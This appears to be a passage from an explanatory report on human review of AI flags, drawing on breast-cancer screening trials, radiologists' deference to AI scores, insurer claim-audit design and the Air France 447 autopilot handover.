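Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study also tested AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which any mammogram the AI scored above a threshold went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither of the two human readers had selected it. De Vries and colleagues report that another arrangement, in which the AI replaced one of the two human readers, led to 4% more cancers found at screening and 4% fewer callbacks than two human readers.

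The strongest evidence that AI can direct reviewers' time safely comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The trial used the AI's risk score, rather than disagreement, to determine whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
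| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 participants) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The callback and false-positive rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?*. The last two rows come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

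Cancers diagnosed between screenings include some that the radiologists missed, so a system that saved time by overlooking disease would tend to raise their rate. The rate was lower with AI, which could be due to chance, but the trial met the criterion set in advance for showing that the AI was not unacceptably worse.

### Rare errors and deference to the AI

Reviewers adjust to how often they expect to find something. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The same mammograms had already gone through ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

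| | Ordinary screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mammograms flagged | 34% | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| Cancers flagged | 64% | 84% | 78% | 69% |
| Cancer-free mammograms flagged | 4% | 33% | 15% | 4% |

The radiologists in the study flagged far more of the same images than the original readers did, including more than seven times as many from women without cancer. They were different people and no patient depended on their decisions, which may explain part of the difference. But the pattern is also consistent with people becoming more suspicious the more often they find something.

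With AI support, the radiologists' rates were between their unaided rates and the AI's own, as they would be if the radiologists partly deferred to it. They flagged 69 fewer cancer-free mammograms with its help, but also 23 fewer cancers. The AI alone flagged fewer cancers than the unaided radiologists, so following it more closely would make them miss some they would otherwise have caught. The totals do not show whether the AI had failed to flag those 23.

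London's arbitrators seem to have had the opposite problem of trusting the AI too little, since they dismissed most of its flags on missed cancers. The same organisation can have both problems. A reviewer may drop a correct suspicion because the AI flagged nothing, and may ignore a correct flag after seeing many false ones.

Both effects make the consequences of a lower threshold harder to predict. In the example of 1,000 claims, escalating 150 of them gives reviewers 60 errors to find. If they spot 80%, they correct 48. If they reviewed all 1,000 claims, they would have 100 errors to find, but only one claim in ten would contain one. If they then spotted less than 48% of the errors, they would correct fewer than before, despite reading more than six times as many claims.

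An insurer can measure how well reviewers handle flagged claims by adding claims with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. If the count falls when the queue grows, the insurer should use the lower figure when it sets the threshold for sending claims to review.

### Does the absence of a flag make people less watchful?

PRAIM's software also tagged mammograms that the AI classified as clearly normal. Radiologists still had to read these, and spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may have made them less careful, or the tagged mammograms may just have been easier to read. Reading times from the group without AI support would have helped to separate these explanations, but Eisemann and colleagues could not measure them.

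The researchers ran the AI on that group's mammograms without showing the radiologists its results, so we can see what the radiologists found in images that the AI considered normal.

| Mammograms the AI considered normal | Read with AI support | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a meeting of radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women called back | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
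| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Readers with AI support found cancer in these images at little more than half the rate of readers without it. The tag may have made them less watchful, but they had not simply stopped looking, because they sent just as many of the images to a meeting. They found 20 cancers and the other readers found 25, whereas equal rates would have given about 27 and 18. A difference that large could be chance. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed.

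Even if the tag did reduce radiologists' attention, it had little effect on the overall detection rate. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms in the AI group, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when people read them. This calculation leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

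MASAI's follow-up counts such cancers if they were diagnosed before the next screening. Its results make a large loss of attention unlikely, although the trial cannot separate the effect of the radiologists' attention from that of the AI's marks. The results also come from radiologists who still read every image.

People normally see an insurer's unflagged claims only when they audit unanimous decisions, so the risk lies mainly in those audits. An auditor who knows that every system agreed on a claim may read it more quickly and miss an error, which would make the audit underestimate the rate of unanimous errors. The insurer could reduce this risk by mixing audit claims into the ordinary queue without showing reviewers which claims the systems disagreed on.

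### Sudden handover

A pilot or driver who suddenly has to take control cannot put the decision aside and ask for more evidence, as an insurer's reviewer usually can with a claim. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand.

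Disagreement between instruments triggered this escalation, and the trigger worked, since the readings were unreliable and control passed to people. But the captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the two co-pilots had to work out what was wrong while flying at high altitude at night. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

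The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. The crew never recognised the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA's report attributes the accident partly to the crew's surprise and lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude and in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

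The inconsistent readings revealed a fault but not what to do about it, and the pilots had little time to work that out. Drivers would have even less time to respond to the on-screen warning built for Autopilot by Fridman and colleagues, who did not measure how well drivers handled it.
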